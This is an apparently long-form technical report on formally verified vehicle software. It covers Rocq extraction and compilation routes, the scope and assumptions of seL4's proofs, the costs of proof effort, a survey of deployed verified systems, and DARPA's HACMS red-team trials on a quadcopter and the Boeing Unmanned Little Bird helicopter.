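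An engineer can repair the problem inside the proof assistant, but only after realising that the substitution needs a proof. One way is to clamp the error to between −1,073,741 and 1,073,741 before multiplying, so that the product cannot exceed 1,073,741,000. It is then easy to prove that, for any M up to that figure, the new function gives the same commands as the original does on unbounded integers. Another way is to define 31-bit multiplication in Rocq and prove the sign theorem for it, with a precondition that limits the error. The sensor code then has to guarantee that precondition. Keeping Rocq's own integers also works if the processor is fast enough.

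### Verified routes to machine code

Several projects have reduced what users must trust between the proof assistant and the processor. MetaRocq is a formal model of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq. In 2024, Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau published an OCaml extractor built with MetaRocq, along with a proof that erasure and translation preserve a program's results. Bergeron and Gorna cite this extractor as the verified alternative to the standard one. It produces code in an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler, so users must still trust the rest of that compiler and OCaml's runtime system, including the garbage collector that reclaims memory the program no longer needs.

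CertiRocq, formerly CertiCoq, compiles Rocq functions to Clight instead of OCaml. Clight is a simplified form of C that the verified compiler CompCert can translate to machine code. Bergeron and Gorna call CertiRocq the most principled route from Rocq and describe its chain of compilation steps as largely verified. It does not use the standard extractor's replacement instructions, so an engineer who wants machine integers has to register them separately. The step that inserts them is unproved, so the clamp error could enter there too.

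CakeML is a dialect of the language ML with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. As Ringer and colleagues explain, its developers applied the compiler to itself to produce a verified machine-code version. A companion tool translates functions from HOL4's logic into CakeML and produces a proof for each translation, so this route needs no unverified extractor. CakeML's integers have no size limit, so the controller would compute the right product. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, is applying CakeML to systems programming and verifying CakeML programs as parts of larger systems.

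In *ROSCoq* (2015), Abhishek Anand and Ross Knepper ran a program extracted from Coq on a real robot. The program receives a target position and computes commands for an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot. *ROSCoq* states the relevant physics and the behaviour of the motors as axioms, including some imperfections of real hardware, so its proofs cover the robot's motion as well as its software. The program calculates with exact real numbers, to whatever precision a result requires, so overflow and rounding errors cannot make its results differ from those in the proof. Hand-written code for the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, connects the program to the robot. *ROSCoq* shows that this route is feasible for a simple task, but its users still had to trust the extractor, the compiler, the connecting code and the axioms. Exact arithmetic also needs more time and memory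 than a small controller may have.

### Proved firmware in 50 kilobytes

Memory is a serious obstacle on small devices. Bergeron and Gorna target chips that have as little as 50 KiB of working memory and lack libraries that OCaml's runtime system needs. They therefore extract Rocq functions to Scheme, a compact language, compile that to bytecode, and run the bytecode on Encore!, an interpreter they wrote in Rust.

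The evaluation covered eight pieces of firmware, including message parsers, a PIN counter that cannot rise without a successful check, and an update routine that never reverts to an older version. Each had 105 to 243 lines of program and specification, 35 to 313 lines of proof, and about 100 lines of unverified Rust to drive it. Encore! completed all 31 test cases within the memory budget. CertiRocq's code, built for 27 of those cases, completed 17 and ran out of memory on larger inputs.

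Encore! is slow. On the largest inputs that CertiRocq's code could handle, Encore! executed 4.8 to 10 times as many instructions as that code did. It executed 34 to 589 times as many as ordinary Rust for seven of the programs and 1,849 times as many for the eighth, which Bergeron and Gorna had chosen as an unfavourable case. Garbage collection pauses took up to 309,000 instructions, or about three milliseconds on a processor that executes 100 million instructions per second. They counted instructions on an emulator and have not yet measured how long the pauses last. An engineer would have to do so before using this method for a controller with a deadline.

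The firmware's logic is proved, but no proof yet connects its Rocq source to the bytecode. The rules of the bytecode machine are written down, and the compiler's correctness is stated as a conjecture that a compiled program either returns the value its source would return or stops because of memory, overflow or an out-of-range byte. The evidence is that every run gave the same output as a separately written Rust version, so the step from logic to processor has only been tested on examples.

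They also ran a transaction-signing application on a real Ledger device. The application has about 400 lines of verified logic and proofs and 575 lines of unverified Rust. One of its theorems is that the four fields the parser produces, joined together, equal the original message, so the parser neither drops nor reorders any bytes. A parser that put the whole message into the last field would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem has the same weakness as the first specification for the larger of two integers.

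### A component on seL4

A vehicle's controller often shares a computer with camera software, a radio link and perhaps a whole Linux system. If any of these could overwrite the controller's memory, the verified function would run on corrupted data, or another program would run in its place. seL4 prevents this with capabilities, which the kernel stores itself so that no program can forge them.

In the example, the controller would hold capabilities to receive on the sensor driver's channel and send on the motor driver's. Only the motor driver would have access to the memory addresses that control the motor. Linux would have no capability to access those addresses or to send on the motor driver's channel, so it could not issue a steering command even if an attacker controlled it completely. A program can pass a capability to another program only through a channel that permits the transfer.

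*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) explains that seL4 supplies these mechanisms and leaves the policy to the system's designer. The researchers could therefore verify the kernel once and use the same proofs for many systems, instead of starting again whenever an engineer added a component or changed which components could communicate.

### From specification to machine code

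The proof of seL4 relates four descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the result of each call a program can make to the kernel, including when something goes wrong. An executable specification, based on a Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code and the machine code are the two lowest levels.

The two specifications and the C code are connected by refinement proofs. Such a proof needs a relation that matches the states of the more concrete description with those of the more abstract one. It then has to establish the following for every step:

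> If abstract state a matches concrete state c, and the code can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ that matches c′.

If the starting states match, it follows by induction that every run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification allows. The specification may leave choices open. For example, if it lets the kernel run any ready thread, code that always picks the one that has waited longest is a valid refinement, but code that sometimes picks a stopped thread is not. Because the specification never includes a crash caused by bad C, the proof also excludes null-pointer errors, memory leaks and undefined behaviour, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

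For the last step, the researchers use an ordinary compiler and check its output. An automatic tool compares the machine code for this one program with the formal model of its C code and proves that they agree, so users need not trust the compiler. Klein and colleagues point out that the model does not have to match the C standard. If the compiler and the model deviate from it in the same way, the comparison succeeds and the rest of the proof correctly accounts for the deviation. If only one of them deviates, the comparison normally fails and someone investigates. This step relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which offer less assurance than a small proof checker.

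### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still let programs interfere with one another if the specification allows it. The researchers therefore also proved security theorems about the abstract specification, which hold for the code by refinement. The 2018 article *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the main theorems in terms of an access-control policy, a list of what each component may do to the others.

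Authority confinement means that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it, whatever sequence of kernel calls the components make. An engineer can therefore reason about a short, fixed policy and ignore how capabilities move around while the system runs.

Integrity means that a component cannot change data without the policy's permission. microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) adds that this restriction also covers writes the kernel makes on the program's behalf. The sensor driver, which may send messages to the controller, can affect only its own memory, the controller's message buffer and whether the controller's thread is waiting. It can't change the gain or M, but it can still put an error of 1,100,000 into the message. If the product wraps, the controller will send the wrong command and the kernel will deliver it unchanged to the motor.

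Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn anything about another without permission. It is harder to carry down to the code because ordinary refinement does not preserve it, and Klein and colleagues warn that the transfer needs special care. Suppose a specification allows a call to return any number. Code that returns another component's secret key satisfies that specification, because the key is a number, but it leaks the secret. The theorem covers everything a component could learn from the contents of memory, but not what it could learn from timing.

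None of these theorems ensures that the controller runs on time. For that, seL4 has a separate configuration called MCS (mixed-criticality systems), which supports real-time tasks of differing importance on one processor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 the company Proofcraft finished proving that this configuration's C code meets its specification on RISC-V, an open processor design. The equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way.

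### Which proofs hold on which processors

seL4 runs on more kinds of processor than its proofs cover. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 is not enough to get a verified kernel. The user must choose a verified configuration, a particular combination of processor, features and build options. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, its news from 2026, and Heiser's 2021 announcement about machine code, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

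| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path | yes | yes | announced in 2021, but not listed |
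| 64-bit x86 | yes, except the fast path | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Hypervisor mode lets seL4 run guest operating systems such as Linux. The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for common messages. The most complete set of proofs applies to one 32-bit board, the Sabre Lite, in a configuration without floating-point arithmetic. The clamp controller uses only integers, so it could run in this configuration, but many controllers would need changes first.

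The 64-bit Arm configuration supports both floating-point numbers and guest systems, so its confidentiality proof is an important addition for vehicles. The proof needed new techniques because the kernel loads the state of a virtual processor or a floating-point unit into physical registers and may leave it there when switching to another program (Barry, 2026). The proof had to show that the next program cannot read that state.

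All of these proofs are for a single processor core. Trustworthy Systems is working on a multicore version. One design runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules its verification for completion in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, engineers have to leave the other cores of a modern chip idle or use them without a proof.

### Connecting the components

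The security theorems concern whatever policy the capabilities express. If someone gives Linux access to the motor by mistake, seL4 will enforce that policy as reliably as the intended one. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when capabilities are set up by hand, because even a research drone's mission computer can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities.

CAmkES, a framework for building systems on seL4, generates most of this configuration. The designer describes the components and their connections, and CAmkES produces a list of every object and capability that should exist at the start. A general-purpose initialiser then creates them. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, CAmkES also generated Isabelle/HOL proofs that the list agreed with the designer's description, and researchers proved that the initialiser sets up what the list specifies.

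CAmkES also generates the glue code that carries function calls between components. When the controller calls the motor driver's set_motor function, it calls a generated stand-in, which copies the command into a message and sends it through the kernel. A second piece of generated code unpacks the message and calls the real function. A bug in either piece could corrupt the command even if both components are correct.

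Fernandez, Andronick and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of RPC Stub Code*, generated a proof along with each piece of glue code. If g is the real function and f its stand-in, the theorem is roughly that

{P} g {Q} implies {P} f {Q}

so an engineer who has proved something about the driver's function can use it as though the function were in the same program. P and Q must not mention the message buffer, and g must not alter the glue code's private data. Verifying the generator itself was impractical because it assembled text from templates, so they had Isabelle/HOL check a fresh proof for every system. They did not connect the result to the proof of seL4, and instead assumed that the kernel's message calls behave like a direct function call.

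In 2019 Japheth Lim, a proof engineer at Trustworthy Systems, told a prospective user on the seL4 mailing list that nobody had maintained the proofs about C glue code. He said they no longer worked with the latest CAmkES and had only ever covered some interfaces, and that the group had no timeline for reviving them. Gerwin Klein added on the same list that the team had had limited resources, and suggested that the proofs about the generated capabilities would probably serve the user better. The seL4 Foundation released a new version of CAmkES in 2026, and its list of verified configurations includes system initialisation only for the Sabre Lite board. The glue-code proofs were a working demonstration, but a designer cannot assume that today's CAmkES includes them.

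### What the seL4 proofs assume in 2026

On some processors, the machine-code proofs have removed the compiler and linker from Klein's 2009 list of assumptions. The other assumptions remain, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The unproved start-up code is about 1,200 lines, although researchers once proved an earlier version correct down to a detailed specification. The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, handles kernel entry and exit and some direct access to hardware. The processor must work as the formal model predicts, which rules out tampering and random changes to memory.

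The assumption that managing caches does not affect the kernel's behaviour turned out to be false on real hardware in one case, although the theorem that relies on it was still valid. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (22 July 2026) describes how a program could keep an outdated capability to a block of memory and request cache maintenance on that block. The kernel did not check whether the block was still in use at that address, and crashed. All earlier versions for 32-bit Arm were vulnerable, including verified ones, unless they ran in hypervisor mode. The Foundation rated the bug critical, though it noted that components in CAmkES systems do not receive the capabilities needed to trigger it.

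Devices that write to memory on their own are a particular concern for vehicles. Cameras and network cards often use direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor and therefore the kernel's protection. A faulty camera driver could make the camera overwrite the controller's memory. The Foundation says someone must verify the drivers of such devices for the proofs to still apply. Many chips have an extra unit that restricts what each device can reach, but no verified configuration covers it.

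Timing is the main gap in confidentiality. A program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long its own operations take, because the two share caches and other parts of the processor. Sison (2026) recalls that earlier experiments on x86 and Arm processors found no way to clear many of these shared parts, which made some timing channels impossible to close. He and his colleagues are adding protection against timing channels to seL4's proofs, but this also depends on processors providing the necessary instructions. The gap matters little for a steering controller with no secrets, but more for a component that holds the keys to the radio link.

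The team also had to work out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own use of virtual memory safe. Isabelle/HOL checks that the kernel meets those conditions, but could not detect that one was missing. There was another audit in 2026, this time partly of code that the proofs don't cover even though verified configurations include it. The Foundation then released seL4 17.0.0 and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

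For the clamp controller, the whole path looks like this:

| Link | What researchers have proved | What engineers still have to trust | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in Rocq | Nothing in advance; the engineer proves the range and sign of each command | The wording of the theorems and Rocq's proof checker | Both theorems hold for unbounded integers |
| Extraction | An extractor from Rocq to OCaml, in MetaRocq | The standard extractor, and any replacement of types or functions | With 31-bit integers, +M can become −M |
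| Compilation | CompCert, CakeML and most of CertiRocq | OCaml's compiler and runtime system, or those of Encore! | A correct compiler preserves the wrapped product |
| Input and output | Some CAmkES glue code, in an old version | Drivers, units of measurement and the direction of the motor | A reversed motor defeats a correct command |
| Component on seL4 | Isolation, down to machine code on some processors | Start-up code, assembly code, DMA drivers and, on most boards, the initial capabilities | Linux cannot alter the controller, but a wrong command still reaches the motor |
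| Hardware | Nothing in the seL4 proofs | The processor, caches, sensor and motor | A wrong reading produces a wrong turn |

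## What hand-written proofs have cost and where verified software is in use

An engineer who builds the clamp controller on seL4 can use the kernel's existing proofs, which the seL4 team publishes with the source code, but must write new ones for any other component that the system has to trust. The most complete records of how much work such proofs take come from seL4's developers, who counted their effort and later studied their own proofs. A survey of other verified systems in use is broader but less detailed.

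### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Klein (2009) estimated that proving it correct took about 20 person-years. About 11 of these went into the proof itself, and the other nine into proof tools, automation and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing, documenting and programming the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years, so the proof alone took about five times as much work.

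The proof came to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, or 23 for every line of C. That total includes general libraries. The two refinement proofs alone have about 165,000 lines, or 19 per line of C. The proof also left out the start-up code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it covered 7,500 lines of C, which would make the ratio 27 for all 200,000 lines.

Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every call to the kernel. For example, whenever a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. There were more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated. Connecting the abstract specification to the executable one took eight of the 11 person-years, and the team spent 80 percent of that time on invariants. Connecting the executable specification to the C code took less than three person-years.

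Other accounts of the same project give larger totals, among them slides by Heiser (2009) and a survey by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. They differ mainly because they count different things:

| Source | Person-years | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2009 | about 20 | The correctness proof: 11 for the kernel, 9 for tools and libraries |
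| Heiser, 2009 | 25 | 12 for verifying the kernel, 10 for formal frameworks, 2 for the design in Haskell, and some weeks of programming and testing |
| Klein, 2010 | about 25 | Every part of the project, including exploratory work and models that the team never used |
| Trustworthy Systems | about 25 | Design, documentation, implementation and verification |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 31.2 | 20.5 for correctness, 4.1 for the security theorems, 2 for the machine code, and the rest of the development |

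The figure of 11 or 12 person-years is the relevant one for planning a similar proof, if the existing tools suit the new project. Klein expected his own team, which had just spent years learning how to do such a proof, to need about six person-years for another kernel of this kind.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, took less effort than seL4. Huang and colleagues report that its code and proofs together had taken six person-years by 2016, when it had about 100,000 lines of Rocq. The programming language probably explains part of the difference. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler as functions in Rocq and extracted executable code from them, whereas the seL4 team had to reason about C code that changes memory through pointers.

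### The price of a verified line

*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, July 2014) claims that verified code costs $200–400 per line. Staff of General Dynamics wrote this white paper with members of the seL4 team, and the company had a commercial interest in the figure because it was putting microkernels into its own products. The paper compares its figure with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for designing, building and certifying software at level EAL6 of the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme whose highest level is EAL7.

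Potts and colleagues report that seL4 cost $362 per line for the correctness proof and $78 per line for the security proofs. The total, $440, is slightly above their range. The lower end of that range, $200, is their estimate of what a similar proof would cost the second time. In 2010 Klein calculated a cost of about $700 per line for all 25 person-years, and less than $350 for the 12 person-years spent on the kernel.

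The cost estimate used for comparison has also changed. In 2009 the team quoted $10,000 per line for EAL6, and Heiser's slides compared the resulting $87 million with $6 million for the seL4 proof. A year later Klein used $1,000 per line, which gives $8.7 million. The EAL6 estimate thus fell from more than 14 times the cost of the proof to less than 1.5 times, although the work on seL4 was the same. Klein conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair, because the Common Criteria mostly concern security and a certificate involves more than verification, but argued that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property.

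Most developers never seek such a certificate, so the relevant comparison for them is with ordinary software. Potts and colleagues wrote that $200 per line would be comparable to the cost of similar low-assurance code. In 2017, Klein and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate for embedded systems, putting formal verification at about five times the cost of good conventional engineering. Their figure is safer because it rests on completed work, and it agrees with the 11 person-years of proof for 2.2 person-years of design and programming.

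### How effort grows with the specification

Klein and colleagues summarised three studies of the seL4 proofs that help show how effort grows with the size of a system. One compared the specification and code for each kernel call and found that their sizes rose together almost linearly (a correlation of 0.95 between the executable specification and the C). Another found a similar linear relation between the length of a proof and the person-weeks spent on it.

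The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. The researchers measured the size of a lemma (an intermediate theorem) by the number of different definitions it depends on, and the length of its proof in lines. If a lemma that depends on 100 definitions needs 1,000 lines of proof, one that depends on 200 will need about 4,000. The pattern held in four parts of the seL4 proofs and in two unrelated proofs from a public archive.

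Together, the three results suggest that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held for whole systems, a kernel with ten times seL4's specification would take about 1,100 person-years of proof work, compared with 11 for seL4. Ten separate components of seL4's size would take 110, which is a strong reason to divide a system where its structure allows.

The evidence for the quadratic relation is uneven, however. The fit was usually much weaker until the researchers excluded definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. Nobody can be sure which those are before the proof exists, though the researchers argue that an experienced engineer could guess. The number of lines per definition also varied widely between projects, so a manager cannot apply one project's figure to another. Other researchers examined about 200 entries in the archive and found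 that the relation fitted only about 50 well, though software proofs were the most strongly represented among the best fits.

The advice to divide systems up is also supported by mCertiKOS, a small kernel built in layers, each with its own specification and proof. Huang and colleagues report that a version with about 3,000 lines of code, which can run Linux as a guest, took 13 person-months. Per line, that is less than a third of the effort of seL4's kernel proof. But the two kernels do different things, and some operations on mCertiKOS were up to twice as slow as the developers' baseline, so layering cannot explain the whole difference in effort.

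### The cost of changing verified code

The seL4 team changed its kernel several times during the original proof, although De Millo and colleagues had predicted that nobody would verify software that was going to change. Klein reported that local optimisations took little work to verify again, roughly in proportion to their size. A new kernel call that combined a short sequence of existing calls took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify.

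Larger additions take far more work. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months of design and programming, then 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, about 32 percent of the time spent on verification until then. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustment, but the new features brought many new ones, and the team had to prove that every part of the kernel preserved them, including the unchanged parts.

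Repairing a proof could also take a lot of work even when little code had changed. To speed up calls between programs, the developers introduced capabilities that the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes after one use. The change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but reverifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. Until then the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under restricted conditions, and many proofs relied on those restrictions.

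Huang and colleagues give a lower figure, reporting that verifying a large new feature in seL4 took less than 10 percent of the initial effort. Both figures probably describe the same 1.5 to 2 person-years of work, which is 7 to 10 percent of the 20.5 person-years that the whole correctness proof eventually took.

The proof has survived many later changes to the kernel. In *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) called it the only proof of its scale that people had kept current as the system evolved, which they had done for almost a decade. With the security theorems and other additions, it had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017. It is less clear how much work this upkeep takes each year. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that their studies dealt mainly with first-time proofs, even though maintenance arguably matters more.

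Upkeep is much easier when a solver finds the proofs. iFACTS, a set of tools that helps British air-traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft, has about 250,000 lines of code. Its developers mostly proved the absence of run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. Their tool generated 152,927 formulas and proved 98.76 percent automatically. A full run took three hours, but checking a small change could take seconds, and the developers required a proof of every change before accepting it. However, the guarantee is weaker than seL4's, because a program free of run-time errors can still give a wrong answer.

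### Generating the proof with the code

Researchers at Trustworthy Systems and their colleagues tried to reduce the labour by designing Cogent, a language whose compiler generates part of the proof. Programmers write pure functions, like the clamp function in Rocq. The compiler translates them into both C and Isabelle/HOL, and generates a proof that the C behaves as the Isabelle/HOL functions do. Engineers then prove the properties they need about those functions without having to reason about the C.

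Pure functions normally create new values instead of changing old ones, which would waste memory in a file system. Cogent avoids this with a linear type system, which makes a program use each reference to a changeable object exactly once. No second reference to the object can then exist, so the compiled code can safely overwrite it, while the proof treats the result as a new value. The compiler also rejects a function that doesn't release a buffer. For seL4, people had to prove that objects in memory never overlap, which Cogent's type system ensures automatically.

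To get these benefits, Klein and colleagues left a lot out of the language. Cogent has no loops or recursion, and it cannot express data structures in which several references lead to the same object. Programmers write those parts in C and call them from Cogent, and someone has to verify the C code separately. The team hoped to spread this work across many file systems by reusing the same C library.

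Cogent has been used to write two file systems, and two important operations of one of them, BilbyFs, have been proved correct. The proof took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C in seL4. That is 58 percent less effort, though Klein and colleagues claim a saving of only a third to a half, because the remaining operations might require more invariants. Klein had also said earlier that microkernels, such as seL4, are unusually hard to divide into parts, so a file system might have taken less effort to verify in any language. Most operations ran within 10 to 20 percent of the speed of ordinary C, but a few that copied data inside a loop were about ten times slower.

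### A survey of 32 systems in use

seL4 is only one project, and an unusually well-documented one. Huang and colleagues looked for systems that people had both formally verified and deployed. They circulated a questionnaire from December 2020, which brought in 20 systems, half of them relevant. Following up references and lists of companies gave 65 candidates by October 2021, and 32 of these met their criteria. They confirmed that 21 were still in use or under development. "Deployed" is a generous term here, since it includes any system that anyone can download from the web.

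The 32 systems fall into nine fields. Eight are operating systems or related system software, six are compilers and five are libraries. There are four systems each for aeronautics and networking, two for transport, and one each for nuclear power, databases and verification tools. What their developers proved varies as much as what the systems do:

| System | Use | Main properties proved | Person-years |
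|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiling C | The machine-level program behaves as its source does | 6 |
| HACL* | Cryptographic library, partly used by Mozilla | Results match the published standards; no invalid memory access; some protection against timing leaks | under 1 |
| CoCon | Managing submissions to conferences | Users learn only what the rules allow | 0.25 |
| iFACTS | Air-traffic control in the UK | No run-time errors; some functional correctness | over 50 |
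| Sizewell B | Shutting down a nuclear reactor | The code meets its specification | 250 |

Huang and colleagues report the effort for 24 of the systems, with a median of only two person-years. That median covers only projects that finished. A team that gave up after five years would rarely publish a paper about it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that published accounts usually report successes. The median is therefore a poor guide to how much effort a new project will need, and it doesn't measure the chance of success. The figures also mix different kinds of work. For Sizewell B, a team that grew from 15 to 95 people took 250 person-years to analyse software that others had already written.

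Four teams reported that formal verification had measurably lowered their costs. They worked on two military aircraft (the Lockheed C130J and the Eurofighter Typhoon), the control software of a Dutch road tunnel, and iFACTS. For commercial systems like these, Huang and colleagues often had to rely on the developers' own documents or on interviews with them. Finding errors early quite plausibly saves money in projects that would otherwise need very extensive testing. But the people who did the proofs had reason to present them favorably, and an independent audit of the savings would be much stronger evidence.

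Twenty-two of the same teams reported that they had to depend on unverified components, such as an ordinary compiler or Rocq's extractor. Fourteen reported performance problems, either in the finished software or in the time the proof tools needed. HACL* was a partial exception. Its developers could try a bolder optimisation of one algorithm because they could then prove that it was still correct, and their version was about 2 percent faster than the previous record.

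Teams disagreed about how much expertise the work requires. Members of seven projects, including CompCert and the verified ML compiler CakeML, thought their methods would be difficult for an average developer. But at iFACTS, engineers from varied backgrounds learned the notation and tools after a week of formal training. A solver could prove nearly all of the routine formulas for iFACTS, whereas CompCert's developers had to construct long arguments about the meaning of programs.

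Finishing a proof doesn't guarantee that people will use the software. Most Eiffel programmers kept their old library of data structures when a verified replacement appeared, because their existing code depended on the old one. ExpressOS, a verified mobile kernel with an interface like Android's, met similar resistance. Many of the projects that Huang and colleagues first considered ended at or soon after completion, because their developers had built them only for research.

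### Verified software in vehicles

The survey includes no machine-learning software and no verified graphical interface outside research prototypes. Huang and colleagues conclude that programs with complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs are the easiest to verify. Software that constantly interacts with an unverified outside world, as most autonomous systems do, is harder to verify, partly because it changes so often.

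The driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris shows how engineers can make a vehicle's software easier to verify. The track is divided into blocks, and the software that controls the trains' speed has to determine which are occupied. It must treat a block as occupied if something cuts a light beam at the block's edge or the detector in the block reports a train. That rule is exact, and its inputs are signals that are either on or off. The developers derived about 158,000 lines of Ada from a proved specification, with about 50 person-days of interactive proof, and did no unit testing. Someone still had to check the specification by hand against requirements written in ordinary language. Huang and colleagues judge the method suitable for software based on discrete logic but not for continuous or floating-point calculation, both of which a car on an open street needs a great deal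 of.

Verified kernels have also run on vehicles that move more freely. mCertiKOS has been deployed on the Landshark, an unmanned ground vehicle, and on several American-built cars. In 2017, Klein and colleagues listed uses of seL4 in space, in autonomous aviation and as a platform for connected devices. Their aviation example is a Boeing helicopter that flew in a research programme, which is evidence of successful test flights but not of commercial service. The list is too old to establish which production vehicles or aircraft run seL4 in 2026.

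Potts and colleagues say that by 2014, microkernels from their earlier research were running on more than two billion mobile and embedded devices. Those kernels were forerunners of seL4 and did not have its proof, so this is not a count of verified systems. It is good evidence that a microkernel can be fast and practical enough for mass-market products.

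## Attack trials on verified drones and helicopters

The Boeing helicopter that flew with seL4 was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran from August 2012 to April 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods. A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles before the rebuilding began and again after each stage. These attacks tested the assumptions behind the proofs as well as the verified code, since an attacker can also exploit a wrong setting or a bug in unverified code.

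### The vehicles and the rules of attack

The aircraft work was a project called SMACCM (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models). According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, it cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, and its members were Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the developers of seL4. The researchers tried out their techniques on a small commercial quadcopter with open-source software, which they could all study and change. Boeing's engineers then applied the techniques to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. A separate team did similar work on a small ground robot and a heavy army truck.

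In *The HACMS program*, the programme's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), describe attackers who have no physical access to the vehicle but know everything about it, including its source code. They concentrated on remote attacks because one such attack could hit many vehicles at once, and they assumed that the hardware was correct. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain two further assumptions that the SMACCM team made. An authorised user may give the aircraft any command, even one that destroys it, and an attacker can always jam the link because nobody can close off the radio spectrum. The team therefore required the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands, but could not guarantee that authorised ones would arrive.

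For the first assessment, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also took part in design meetings. By February 2013 they had taken control of all the research vehicles in their original state. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The radio link was easy to hijack because it was unencrypted.

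The attackers compromised the helicopter in less than an hour. They got in through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components, then reached the flight-control computer. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*.

### Three rounds of rebuilding

HACMS had three 18-month phases. In the first, the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software, which had been a single large program with no security. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language Galois designed for this purpose. Ivory has no null pointers or pointer arithmetic, and its arrays have fixed lengths, so its type system can exclude the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit. It compiles to C that can run on small processors. The researchers also made the quadcopter drop any message without valid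 credentials.

The new version had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. It could do most of what the original could, including about 80 percent of the navigation by GPS waypoints. The Red Team tried for six weeks to disrupt it by radio and failed.

In the second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter two computers, like the helicopter's. The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and directs the flight plan. The researchers installed seL4 on the mission computer and added a Linux system with unverified camera software, because designers can rarely replace all the software on a real vehicle.

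This time the Red Team also received root access (full administrator rights) to Linux, as if they had already broken into it. In another six weeks, they failed to break in from outside or escape the Linux partition. In one test, they attacked from inside Linux while the quadcopter was flying. This destroyed the camera software, but everything needed for flight kept working.

Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way and flew it with seL4 in 2015, 18 months earlier than planned. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

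The third phase dealt with malicious insiders and suppliers. Both aircraft received a geofence, a runtime monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The helicopter also received a module that determines whether it is on the ground. Fisher and colleagues report that the researchers proved these helicopter modules functionally correct, a much stronger property than memory safety.

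### Inside the quadcopter's mission computer

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified design for the quadcopter's mission computer:

```
ground station <-> radio link <-> cryptography <-> CAN driver <-> flight computer

|
                                 Linux (camera, WiFi)
```

The radio component sends and receives encrypted messages but has no keys. The cryptography component decrypts each incoming message, checks that it comes from the ground station, and forwards valid commands to the driver for the CAN bus, the internal network that leads to the flight computer. Linux runs in a virtual machine, which contains the camera, its drivers, the WiFi link and the older payload software. The virtual machine can pass image-recognition results to the cryptography component, which sends them to the ground.

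The designers assumed that an attacker might control everything inside Linux and every communication from outside. They required four properties, each of which follows from isolation together with correct behaviour by the cryptography component:

| Required property | What isolation has to ensure | What the cryptography component has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only authenticated commands from the ground reach the flight computer | No other component can send to the CAN driver | Check every command and forward only valid ones |
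| Keys do not leak | No other component can read the memory that holds them | Never put a key into a message |
| No additional messages reach the flight computer | No other component can send to the CAN driver | Add no messages of its own |
| Payload software cannot influence the flight | Linux can exchange messages only with the cryptography component | Never treat data from Linux as a command |

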